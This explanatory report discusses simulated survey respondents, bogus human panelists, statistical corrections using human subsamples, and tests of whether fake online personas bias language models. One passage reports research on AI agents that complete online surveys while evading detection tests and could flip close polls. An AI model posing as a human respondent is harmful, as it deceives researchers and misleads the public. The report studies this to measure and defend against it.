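A test of simulated respondents depends on the human survey used for comparison, and human surveys also include people who lie about who they are. Almost anyone can join an opt-in panel, claim to be a 22-year-old Hispanic woman and collect a small reward for each survey. This is much like using a fake persona on social media, though the usual motive is money instead of politics.

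### Opt-in panels and random recruitment

The size of the problem depends heavily on how a panel finds its members. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes a comparison from 2021, in which researchers put the same questions to six samples of about 5,000 Americans. Three samples came from opt-in sources and three from randomly recruited panels. The researchers compared the results with up to 28 figures from government surveys and official records:

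| Group | Average error, opt-in samples | Average error, randomly recruited panels |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 5.8 points | 2.6 points |
| Ages 18 to 29 | 11.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Hispanic adults | 10.8 points | 3.6 points |

Much of the opt-in error seems to come from bogus respondents who say "yes" to almost anything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of all respondents and 19% of those who described themselves as Hispanic said yes to at least 10 of 16 questions. In the random panels, 1% to 2% of respondents did so. Many of the respondents who said they were Hispanic probably were not. Fraudsters may claim to belong to groups that researchers want to reach, or they may say yes to the question about Hispanic origin as they do to other questions.

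Opt-in panels also offer fraudsters far more money. Pew Research Center gives the example of someone who runs five AI accounts on opt-in panels, each taking 200 surveys a day for $1 apiece, and earns $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's own panel gets fewer than two surveys a month and could earn about $22.

Random recruitment doesn't guarantee accuracy. All three random panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within 1 point. The random panels were probably too high because politically engaged people are more willing to join. Pew also accepts that opt-in polls can give similar results to random ones for the views of all adults, such as their opinion of the president. But a researcher checking a silicon sample usually needs reliable figures for groups within the population, and opt-in panels do worst on those.

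### Three ways to screen respondents

Pew's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (August 2026) used a November 2024 opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults to test three methods for removing bogus respondents.

The first method was trap questions about things almost nobody has done. For example, 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social network that Pew had made up. The second was a commercial prescreening service, which looks for inattentive answers and technical signs of fraud. The third was to ask for names and addresses and keep only the people Pew could find in a national voter database.

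| Measure | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a nonsensical, irrelevant or AI-written comment | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average effect of answer order | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

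The answer-order effect is the extra support an answer gets from being listed first, which should be close to zero if people read the options carefully. Trap questions and prescreening roughly halved this effect. They also removed most of the respondents who said yes indiscriminately, but many of the bad comments remained.

Voter-file matching made the data worse because it mostly removed genuine people. About half of the respondents declined to give their contact details, and only 3% of those who declined said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, possibly someone else.

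Trump won by about 2 points, so the tie in the unscreened sample was fairly close. Genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris, but bogus respondents partly offset this error by leaning towards Trump. Respondents who had given bad comments favoured him by 29 points. All three screening methods removed some of this offset and moved the estimate further from the actual result. Pew suspects that bogus respondents name whoever won, because they favoured Biden in an earlier survey about the 2020 election.

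### A religious revival that random surveys did not find

Bogus respondents have already misled the public about how many people go to church. A 2024 YouGov survey for the Bible Society, a British charity, found that 12% of people attended at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018, with a particularly large rise among the young. The charity announced a "quiet revival", which the press covered widely.

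Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* compared this with the British Social Attitudes survey, which recruits at random. In that survey, 8% of people aged 18 to 34 were churchgoing Christians in 2018 and 6% in 2024. The Bible Society retracted its study in March 2026.

YouGov's *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* reports that a new analysis found enough fraudulent respondents to change the key result by a few points. The survey was unusually vulnerable because it set quotas for young people from each ethnic group, and fraudsters target such groups, where few genuine respondents are available. YouGov had found no problem when it rechecked the data after journalists first took an interest, so even a careful second check can miss this kind of fraud.

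The false result may also outlast the retraction, since a future model could learn from news articles about the revival that young Britons are devout. Bogus survey answers could then influence a silicon sample even if nobody posed as a young churchgoer on social media. Nobody seems to have tested whether this has happened.

### AI agents that answer surveys

Humans write many of the bogus answers in online surveys. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes a researcher who found that apparent bots were often people in other countries answering surveys for money. But AI could let one person submit bogus answers on a much larger scale.

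In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed that an AI agent could complete online surveys and evade detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys Scientists Rely On*. He also estimated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents could have changed who was ahead in polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Bots Can Manipulate Online Polls, New Research Shows*.

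The numbers are small mainly because those polls were close. In a poll of 1,500 people, a candidate with a one-point lead is ahead by 15 people. Adding 16 fake supporters of the other candidate would reverse the order but change each candidate's share by only about half a point. That is a serious problem for a headline about who is winning, but it would hardly affect a test of a silicon sample.

Westwood's experiment also doesn't show how many such agents are taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that passing a single survey is much easier than keeping up a credible account on a panel that tracks its members over time. The distinction they draw is fair, though one of them works for the survey platform Prolific, another used to advise it, and the journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

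The best measurements so far come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave detection tests to 211 people in person to learn how often humans fail. Only 2.4% failed any of the five most effective tests. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Qualtrics, which is also developing synthetic panels, had a rate of 19.6%.

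These figures may overcount AI agents, because a human who pastes in text can also fail the tests, and they come from only 76 to 205 respondents per platform. The true number could also be higher, because an agent designed with full knowledge of the tests evaded them every time. That agent cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1, so for now it would appeal more to someone who wanted to change a result than to someone who wanted to make money.

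A study funded by Prolific found much less AI use. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake and hasn't let outsiders test its detection tool. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, which probably lowered the figures. Both studies still single out Mechanical Turk, so the choice of platform matters.

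Real participants can also bring AI text into human data by asking a chatbot to write their answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question, though not all of them were necessarily using AI. If many were, a silicon sample might match the survey closely because language models had written part of both.

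### Judging a model against a contaminated survey

Suppose 40% of a group supports a policy, but 10% of the survey's respondents are bogus and say yes 90% of the time. The survey will then show 45% support (0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 90%). A model that estimates 45% will look perfect although it is 5 points too high, and a model that correctly estimates 40% will look 5 points too low, so a company that used the survey to choose between them would pick the wrong one.

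Still, bad human data can explain only a limited amount of error. If a tenth of a group's respondents are bogus, they can't move its figure by more than 10 points. The Cooperative Election Study, which Shor and colleagues used as their benchmark, draws on YouGov's opt-in panel, so it may well contain some bogus respondents. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error of 29.5 points for Republicans is too large to blame on them unless they made up more than a quarter of the group.

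Researchers can check whether respondents say yes regardless of the question by asking a random half of the sample whether the government should adopt a policy and the other half whether it should reject it. If everyone has a view and answers honestly, the percentages saying yes in the two halves should add up to about 100. In the example, they would be 45% and 63%, or 108% in total. Genuine respondents also sometimes agree too readily, so a high total suggests a problem with the data but doesn't show how many respondents are fake.

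### Correcting a silicon sample with human answers

A researcher who has some good human data can use it to correct the simulation as well as to judge it. The method requires a subsample of real people who answer the question themselves and whom the model also simulates. The corrected estimate is

mean simulated answer for everyone + mean of (human answer − simulated answer) in the subsample.

Suppose a silicon sample puts support for a policy at 62%. For the people in the subsample, the model predicts 60% support, but the actual figure is 50%. The model therefore overestimates support by about 10 points, and the corrected estimate is 62 + (50 − 60), or 52%.

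The same sum can be written as 50 + (62 − 60). The 50% comes from the human answers. The simulation is used only to adjust that figure up by 2 points, because the people in the subsample seem slightly less favourable than the whole population.

This is why the correction works whatever caused the model's error, though it doesn't reveal the cause. If fake personas had raised simulated support by 6 points throughout the population, they would have raised the 62% and the 60% by the same amount, on average, and the difference would still be 2 points. The same is true of errors from instruction tuning or the order of the prompt.

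The method requires a subsample drawn at random from the population that the silicon sample is meant to represent. Otherwise, the model's average error in the subsample may differ from its error elsewhere. Some people can have a higher chance of selection than others, as long as the researcher knows those chances and weights the answers accordingly. The researcher must also use the same model and prompt for everyone, and must not train the model on the subsample's answers, because that would make it look more accurate than it is.

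The human respondents must also have answered the question under study. *Validating language models as study participants*, a 2025 article on a statistics blog, argues that a model's success on some tasks isn't enough evidence that it will succeed on related ones. The article instead recommends collecting a small set of paired human and simulated answers for each new estimate.

### How much precision the simulation adds

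With one human answer and one simulated answer for each person in the subsample, the variance of the corrected estimate is roughly

Var(simulated)/N + Var(human − simulated)/n,

where N is the number of simulated respondents outside the subsample and n is the number of people in it. Simulated answers are cheap, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The second term depends on n and on how well the model predicts individuals.

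A mediocre model can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human answers alone. Researchers therefore usually multiply every simulated answer by a number between 0 and 1, called λ (lambda), which they choose to minimise the estimate's variance. Setting λ to 0 removes the simulated answers, and setting it to 1 gives the plain formula above.

To continue the example, suppose there are 100 people in the subsample and 10,000 other simulated respondents. The model gets 72% of individual answers right, like the best model in Shor and colleagues' draft. The results would be:

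| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human answers alone | 50% | ±9.8 points |
| Plain correction (λ = 1) | 52% | ±10.2 points |
| Tuned correction (λ = 0.46) | 50.9% | ±8.8 points |

The tuned correction is as precise as a survey of about 125 people. A survey of 1,000 people would be far more precise, with a margin of error of 3.1 points, and would need no simulation.

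In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) measured the gains on real surveys. They used a national survey of what Americans eat and two questions from Pew's randomly recruited panel, one about living standards and one about the Supreme Court. They simulated the answers in four ways, using small models such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, and corrected the results with 100 human answers.

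Without correction, the average error of the four methods ranged from 35% to 86% of the true value. The paper's abstract gives the lower end as 24%, but that figure is for a baseline that reused people's answers from the previous day or picked answers at random. This baseline had a lower average error than all four simulations. The tuned correction reduced the error to between 3% and 5%.

A survey of 100 randomly chosen people would give an unbiased estimate without the simulation, so the simulation contributes only added precision, which averaged between 1% and 7% for the four methods. The best single result was 14%, on the diet survey, where 100 human answers with the simulation were as precise as 114 without it. The plain correction reduced precision, making 100 human answers only as precise as about 57 to 68 would be alone.

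Gligorić, who worked on the study, gives an example of why the gains are so small. Women in their late sixties with the same ethnicity, similar weights and no special diet still ate very different amounts, and the model could not distinguish between them. Better models may help, but no model can predict a difference that isn't in the persona prompt.

A model reduces the need for human judgments more when it is given the same material as the humans. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) reduced the number of human judgments by more than 25% in three text-labelling tasks, such as rating the politeness of online requests. Their method prompts the model to rate its confidence and sends humans more of the doubtful cases. It then gives extra weight to the cases that had a low chance of selection, so that confident mistakes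 don't bias the result.

Choosing whom to interview in the same way would be less efficient if fake personas' posts had made the model confident about a false opinion. The researcher would interview few members of the affected group, and each would carry a large weight. The estimate would still be right on average, but it would vary more from one survey to the next.

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) gives a method for planning the balance of human and simulated answers. When simulated answers are plentiful, adding them makes n human answers about as informative as n/(1 − ρ²) human answers alone, where ρ is the correlation between human and simulated answers. 100 human answers are then equivalent to 114 at a correlation of 0.35 and about 200 at 0.71.

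This saves money only if the predictions cost less than the human answers they save. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) say in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* that a human answer typically costs several dollars and a prediction often costs less than a cent. At $3 per human answer, a 7% gain on 100 people is worth $21, but 10,000 predictions at half a cent each cost $50. The same gain on 1,000 people would be worth $210, although Krsteski and colleagues found that the percentage gain shrinks as the number of human answers grows.

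### One correction for many groups

Correcting the topline does not correct the estimate for each group. Suppose half the population is rural and half is urban, and 50% of each group supports a policy. The model estimates 70% support among rural people and 50% among urban people, so its topline is 10 points too high. Subtracting 10 points from both estimates corrects the topline, but it leaves the rural estimate too high, at 60%, and lowers the urban estimate, which was right, to 40%.

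Krsteski and colleagues saw some of this in the diet survey, where an overall correction reduced the error in six of the seven groups they checked but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. Fake personas would tend to cause the same problem, since they impersonate some groups much more than others.

The remedy is to calculate a separate correction for each group, which requires enough real respondents from each. If a group makes up 12% of the population, a random subsample of 100 will contain about 12 of its members, and their answers alone would have a margin of error of roughly 28 percentage points. Interviewing more people from small groups solves this but removes much of the saving that made simulation attractive.

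### Bogus respondents in the subsample

The correction assumes that the human answers are true. Suppose real support is 48%, but 5% of the respondents in the human subsample are fake and say yes 90% of the time. The human figure becomes 0.95 × 48 + 0.05 × 90, or 50.1%. On average, the corrected estimate will also be 50.1%, however accurate the model is.

This error has the same formula as the error from fake personas in training text. If 19% of respondents were bogus, like the share of supposed Hispanic respondents who said yes to nearly everything in Pew's 2021 comparison, the error would be 8 points.

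A bigger subsample from the same panel doesn't help. With 100 people, the margin of error is so wide that an error of 2.1 points hardly matters, but with 10,000 the margin is about 1 point, and the researcher will be confident in a wrong answer. Random recruitment largely avoids bogus respondents, but the correction still inherits the panel's other faults. A silicon sample corrected with one of the random panels in Pew's comparison would have overstated turnout by 8 or 9 points.

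### Checks that need few human answers

Researchers can find some faults before they pay for any interviews. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two checks and applies them to ratings of how harmful various claims are to particular groups of people.

The first check is logical consistency. If a model's average harmfulness rating for a claim is 2 out of 6 for men and 4 for women, its rating for the average person should lie between 2 and 4. A stricter version requires the same mix of men and women to explain the averages for every claim on a topic. Neumann and colleagues tested six models on four divisive topics with four prompts, or 96 combinations. The rating for the average person fell between those for the two groups on at least 80% of claims in only 12 combinations, and only 19 combinations passed the stricter version.

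These results are bad, but they may exaggerate the problem. Several models gave men and women nearly the same ratings, which leaves a very narrow range for the average to fall into. If the rating is 3.0 for men and 3.1 for women, an average of 3.2 fails the check, though few users would care about an error that small.

The second check tests whether the gaps between groups match common sense. Men and women should agree that it is harmless to say a circle is round, but they should differ on some claims about abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. Responses from GPT-4 and Mistral showed no significant difference on either subject, while those from the GPT-3.5 models showed one on both. Statistical significance is again a strict standard for the harmless claims, where GPT-5 mini failed because of a gap of 0.11 points on a six-point scale.

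Compared with a small human survey, the GPT-3.5 models tended to exaggerate gender differences on less divisive topics, and the other models understated them on divisive ones. Training GPT-3.5 further on human ratings of 40 claims made its gender gaps match the human ones on every topic, but it then passed 19% of the thresholds in the basic consistency check, down from 44%.

Failing these checks is a good reason to stop or change the method, but a model can pass and still be wrong. In the earlier example of a proposed tax, fake personas raised retirees' apparent support by 14 points. The results would still pass both checks, because the topline lay between the figures for retirees and younger people, and retirees were still the less favourable group, as expected.

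## How large the effect could be, and how to tell it from other errors

A simple calculation shows how much influence fake personas would need to cause errors like those that Pew and others found in simulated groups. It adapts the earlier formula for the subgroup error, in which p is a group's real support for a policy and q is the support in the fake text. In place of the fake share of the group's posts, it uses s, the fake text's share of everything that shapes the model's answer for the group. The group's simulated support then moves by

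s × (q − p).

This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured s for a real group.

Suppose 30% of a group supports a policy, 90% of the fake text supports it, and s is 2%. The group's figure rises by 0.02 × 60, or 1.2 points. If the group makes up 12% of the population, the topline rises by about 0.14 points, far too little for an ordinary poll to detect. A 12-point error in the group would require an s of 20%. Shor and colleagues' draft reports an average error of 29.5 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo on Republicans, which would require an s of almost 50%. That average covers 30 questions, and fake personas write about only a few issues. If they shifted three of the 30 answers by 12 points each, they would add at most 1.2 points to the average.

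The next table puts some measured shares of text into the formula, keeping the 60-point gap.

| Text | Share | Shift if s equalled that share |
|---|---|---|
| IRA tweets about Charlottesville, at a hundred times the number found | 0.06% | 0.04 points |
| Chinese web documents that overlap with state text | 1.64% | 1 point |
| Uyghur web pages from government-controlled outlets | about 10% | about 6 points |
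| Chinese documents about particular leaders or institutions that overlap with state text, highest rate | 24% | 14 points |

Only the first row concerns fake personas. The two Chinese rows come from the same corpus but differ so much because one counts all documents and the other only those on a narrow subject.

### Why influence differs from the share of text

The planted brand comments that Graf and colleagues tested had far more influence than their share of tokens suggests. They made up 0.001% of the training tokens but moved the largest base model 11.2 of the possible 47.5 points towards the promoted brand, which would make s about 24%. After instruction tuning, s fell to about 5%.

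A small number of fake documents could matter partly because most of a corpus has nothing to do with any given question. In the pretraining datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined, an average of 5.4% of documents leaned left or right. Suppose one in a thousand of those documents, or 0.0054% of the corpus, bears on a particular group's view of a particular policy. If fake documents about that view made up 0.001% of the corpus, they would be almost a fifth of the relevant documents.

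Training also gives some text more weight. According to figures from Ceron and colleagues, OLMo 3's developers used 10% of the pretraining computation on a final, more carefully filtered dataset less than a twentieth the size of the main one. Each byte in it therefore counted about two and a half times as much as a byte in the main one. Fake comments are probably less likely to get into such a dataset, which would reduce their influence.

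The form of the text may matter too. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that models learned beliefs from reactions that implied them. The effect was about as large without the test items most similar to the training examples. *Assert, don't describe* (2026), a study of text about animal welfare, found that moral judgements shifted a model more than concrete descriptions of the same scenes. Fake personas often write in the first person and pass judgement, so their posts might shift a model more than neutral text of the same length. Neither study tested this with persona prompts.

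For small groups, minor languages and obscure issues, s may be larger because fake posts compete with less genuine text, as in the earlier example of 250 fake posts. If a fake post and a genuine one have equal influence, 500 fake posts are enough to bring s to 20% where real members of the group have written 2,000. An error in such a small group would be hard to detect in the topline, even with reweighting.

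### Text about a group by outsiders

Real people outside a group also influence how a model portrays it, as fake personas do. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, point out that online text rarely states its author's identity. When a phrase such as "Asian person" appears, the writer may well be a non-Asian person talking about Asian people.

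To test this, the researchers ran studies with 3,200 people, covering 16 identities. Some participants answered questions as members of a group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. They then used six measures to judge whether the answers from each of four language models were closer to the members' or the imitators', which gave 24 comparisons per question for each group.

When asked what life is like for a member of the group, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On questions such as immigration, the pattern was also common for women and Generation Z. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, playing a person with impaired vision, brought up being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border, which few blind people seem likely to mention first.

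Black people were not among the groups that stood out, although the IRA heavily impersonated Black activists. This is evidence against a large effect from the trolls, but it is weak because the questions were not chosen with the trolls' posts in mind.

Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the models' answers closer to those of group members. Wang and colleagues suggest that names appear more often with a person's own writing. Using names would therefore help against text written openly by outsiders, but it might do nothing about impostors, because fake personas have names too.

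### A preference for the most common answer

A model can also make a group look too uniform by giving its most common answer too often. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, prove that this is the best strategy for a model rewarded only for matching people's answers. If a share p of a group says yes and the model says yes with probability q, the chance of a match is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

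When more than half of people would say yes to a question, a model that answers at random matches more of them the more often it says yes. If 60% of people say yes, a model that says yes 60% of the time matches 52% of people, while one that always says yes matches 60%.

In one study, GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models answered questions about abortion and immigration for 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion. In 40% of the combinations, more than 95% of the human answers on abortion were the same. GPT-4 and the largest Llama model reached that level of agreement in 80% of combinations. On immigration, the figure was 30% for humans and close to 100% for the three larger models. The real difference is probably greater, because the survey averaged only about 16 people per combination, and a combination with one respondent is unanimous by definition.

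The proof applies less well to pretraining than Li and colleagues suggest. The logarithmic penalty in pretraining is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If 60% of people say yes, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% has an average penalty of 0.67, compared with 1.85 for a model that gives it 99%. A preference for the majority answer is therefore more likely to come from later tuning or from how researchers collect the answers.

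Such a preference would also change the effect of fake text. In the earlier example, with 30% real support, fake posts would have no effect on a model that always gave the majority answer until s reached a third. But if real support were 49%, an s of 2.5% would be enough to create an apparent majority, and simulated support would jump from 0% to 100%, a much larger error than the simple formula predicts.

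### Instruction tuning and the way of asking

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 Pew questions with Americans' answers. Models tuned on human feedback generally matched the public less closely than base models did. One OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, expressed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden. These models are old, and the study could not fully separate the effect of tuning from that of other differences between them.

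*Emulate or Estimate?*, a later study by Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), compared three base models, each with a tuned version of the same model. The researchers had each model answer 59 questions about economics as a member of various groups, then measured how far apart the groups' answers were. The base models typically shrank the differences to about 70% of their human size, while the tuned models roughly doubled them.

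Both models in a pair share the same pretraining text, so that text alone can't explain why only the tuned model exaggerates. This is the best evidence that much of the exaggeration found in silicon samples doesn't come from trolls. Trolls may still have influenced the base models, though. The study also used small open models, because the companies that make the leading models don't release the base versions.

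Tuning can also help. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 pairs of base and tuned models across 20 datasets of human answers. Tuning raised a model's score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but lowered it where opinion was most divided. Further analysis attributed a gain of 6.46 points to a direct effect of tuning, probably better instruction-following, and a loss of 1.74 points to narrower answers. However, the researchers read the base models' answers from token probabilities and asked the tuned models to state percentages, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of how the answers were collected.

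Question format alone can cause large errors. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, asked simulated respondents to tick every option that applied to them. In three surveys run on several models, 66 of the 128 options got no ticks. When the same personas instead gave a probability for each option, no option was left at zero. With two of five models, no simulated American reported visiting an emergency room, compared with 22.1% of real respondents. Influence operations have no obvious reason to hide emergency room visits. Doudkin works for Minds AI Labs, but the result reflects poorly on simulated panels.

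*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, on 13 opinion questions, varying the order and phrasing of the prompt reduced the distance between simulated and human answers from 0.48 to about 0.38, where 0 is a perfect match. Varying the prompt would not normally reduce an error caused by fake opinions in the training text.

The breadth of the errors also points to a general cause. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured how much of the variation in people's answers was explained by group membership. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. The four models exaggerated the influence of group membership on most of the questions tested, including questions about values asked in 63 countries, and the larger models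 were no better. Influence operations target particular groups and subjects, so they are a poor explanation for an error this widespread.

### Real people who post a lot

Researchers have much better evidence about how much text vocal real users write than about how much comes from fake ones. Pew Research Center (2019) found that 6% of American adults with public Twitter accounts wrote 73% of American adults' tweets about national politics. *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025) describes the same pattern in later research.

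If support for a policy is d points higher among the prolific 6% than among everyone else, counting tweets instead of people overstates support by (0.73 − 0.06) × d, or 0.67d. A 10-point difference therefore produces an error of 6.7 points. Fake personas with a 60-point gap would produce the same error if s were about 11%.

Prolific users seem to differ from the rest. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) found that the most active 1% of commenters on news sites were more likely to post hateful comments than less active ones, with especially large gaps on politics. In the Twitter debate about Catalan independence, the most active users clustered more tightly around three positions, according to *Relationship between ideology and language in the Catalan independence context* (2026). A model trained on such a debate could overstate how sharply opinion is divided, even if none of the personas were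 fake.

But vocal users can't explain all of the errors either. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) had models imitate real people who discussed the 2024 American election online. Giving a model more information about a user made its replies more consistent with that person's ideology, but also more extreme. The models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. The replies were compared with the same users' own posts, so the models must have added the extra extremism. This could contribute to the larger errors Pew found for simulated Republicans.

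### A warning from Taiwan

Some results that look like the work of an influence operation can have other explanations. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, used a telephone survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 election. They gave three open models a person's demographics and answers to 28 questions, then had the models predict that person's answers to 14 others. The prompt also included how the whole population had answered.

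The models did worst on sovereignty, which the survey measured on a scale from 0 (independence) to 10 (unification with China). They predicted the exact answer 23.3% of the time, compared with 56.1% for a random forest, a standard statistical method trained on other respondents' answers. Influence operations have often targeted Taiwan's relationship with China, so they may have contributed to the models' errors, but these figures alone don't show that they did.

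The other results don't support this very well. The models got 58.6% right when asked whether relations with China were getting better, staying the same or getting worse. They also did poorly on the other two questions with 11-point scales, scoring 24.7% on feelings about a presidential candidate and 29.5% on feelings about a party. An exact match is harder with 11 options than with three or four.

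The long scale doesn't explain everything, because the random forest did much better on sovereignty than on the other two long scales. Ku and colleagues tentatively suggest that safety training may have made the models evasive on a sensitive subject. When they used versions modified to remove the tendency to refuse requests, accuracy on sovereignty fell from 28.2% to 18.6% for gpt-oss and rose from 12.0% to 18.5% for Gemma 3. Two of the three models also spread their answers more widely than real people did, whereas evasive answers might be expected to cluster around the middle.

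Most importantly, the study reports how often the models were wrong about sovereignty, but not whether their answers leaned towards independence or unification. An operation promoting unification should push answers towards unification. Ku and colleagues also did not examine the training text or compare models trained with and without the operation's posts. The design therefore could not show that an operation caused the error, and they do not claim that one did.

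### Tests that could identify a cause

The explanations predict different patterns of error, which gives researchers something to test:

| Explanation | Where the error should be largest |
|---|---|
| Fake personas | Impersonated groups, on the issues the accounts discussed and in the direction they argued |
| Text by outsiders | Groups that others write about more than members write about themselves |
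| Preference for the most common answer | Closely divided questions, whatever the group |
| Instruction tuning | Tuned models, but not their matched base models |
| Vocal real users | Groups whose frequent posters differ most from other members |

The most convincing test would be to train matched models with and without identified fake-account text. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a general method in which researchers choose test questions, find the relevant documents, add or remove them, retrain the model, and compare its answers. In its experiments on factual knowledge, adding relevant documents generally helped a model learn a fact, and removing them made learning less likely. But models failed to learn some facts even with the extra documents, and still learned others after the removal. Graf and colleagues used a similar design for brands, but not for the opinions of a group.

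Researchers could test the effect of fake personas with the three million IRA tweets that Linvill and Warren released. They would train one model on a corpus containing the tweets by supposed Black activists, a second on the same corpus with those tweets replaced by real Black activists' tweets on the same subjects, and a third on the corpus with neither. If only the first model became more hostile to Hillary Clinton when answering as a Black voter, the trolls' text would be the likely cause. Its answers as other personas would show whether the effect was specific to that group, as in the retired-teacher test suggested earlier. If the first two models changed equally, the amount of activist text would matter more than its authenticity.

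Finding no difference would mean that this amount of text had no detectable effect on models of that size. To detect a shift of around a point, researchers would need about 65,000 simulated answers from each model, which gives a margin of error of half a point on the difference. They would also need to repeat the training several times, because two models trained on identical text can differ. Base models need particular care. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites research in which base models' survey answers varied too much with the wording of the prompt to be a usable measure of political bias.

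The nearest thing to a test with a real campaign's text is a 2026 study, cited in *Assert, don't describe*, showing that Wikipedia edits by animal-welfare advocates changed language models' predictions. The advocates were not posing as members of another group, so the study supports an effect of campaign text but not of impersonation.

Comparing models from before and after an operation takes less work, since the models may already exist. Suppose simulated support for a policy rises from 40% to 47% in the impersonated group and from 42% to 45% in a similar group. The difference between the two changes is 4 points, which excludes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general shift in the developer's tuning. If surveys show real opinion moved 1 point further in the first group than in the second, 3 points remain unexplained.

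Any remaining difference could come from an influence operation, but it could also come from a change in tuning or in real users' posts that affected only one group. The IRA's campaign began before useful language models existed, so researchers would have to train new ones on dated releases of Common Crawl to make the comparison. For the network that Alethea found in 2025, they could compare base models from the same developer, some with training text that ends before the network became active and others with text that ends after. Nobody appears to have made this kind of comparison for a simulated group.

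Researchers could also compare groups that operations impersonated with similar groups that they left alone. Existing results give a rough idea of what to expect. Santurkar and colleagues found that all their models poorly represented people over 65, Mormons and widowed people, none of whom the operations described above focused on impersonating. In *SimBench*, scores fell by 9.91 points when models simulated groups defined by religious practice, by 4.97 for political groups and by 1.24 for men and women. The drop for political groups is consistent with an effect from fake personas, but the larger drop for religious practice needs another explanation.

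These studies did not choose groups to test impersonation, and any two groups differ in many ways. Comparing issues within one group would avoid those differences. For example, the IRA's right-wing trolls attacked Mitch McConnell but rarely mentioned taxes. If the error in simulated Republicans' views were larger for McConnell than for taxes, and in the trolls' direction, that would suggest impersonation had contributed. Equal errors on both subjects would point to a broader cause. Genuine Trump supporters also attacked McConnell, so a larger error there would still need to be confirmed with the retraining test.

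Finally, researchers could try to trace an answer to particular training documents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two methods. OLMoTrace searches a model's training text for long word-for-word matches with its output. Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if one training document had slightly more weight. Raising the weight by a small amount ε changes the penalty on a chosen answer by about ε times the document's influence score.

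OLMoTrace is little use for a one-word survey answer, because "yes" appears throughout the training data. A researcher would have to ask the simulated respondent for a reason and search for text matching it. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) took a similar approach to moral questions with the open model OLMo 2 32B. It found few matching passages, mostly in the explanations rather than the final decisions. As with DFRLab's recitation test, a match with a known troll's post would not prove that the post had changed the answer, and finding no match would not rule it out.

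Influence functions come closer to measuring s, but *Assert, don't describe* notes that they require too much computation for large models. They might be practical for a small open model and a few thousand known fake posts. If the fake posts had much higher influence scores than genuine posts on the same subject, they would be good candidates for removal in a retraining test.
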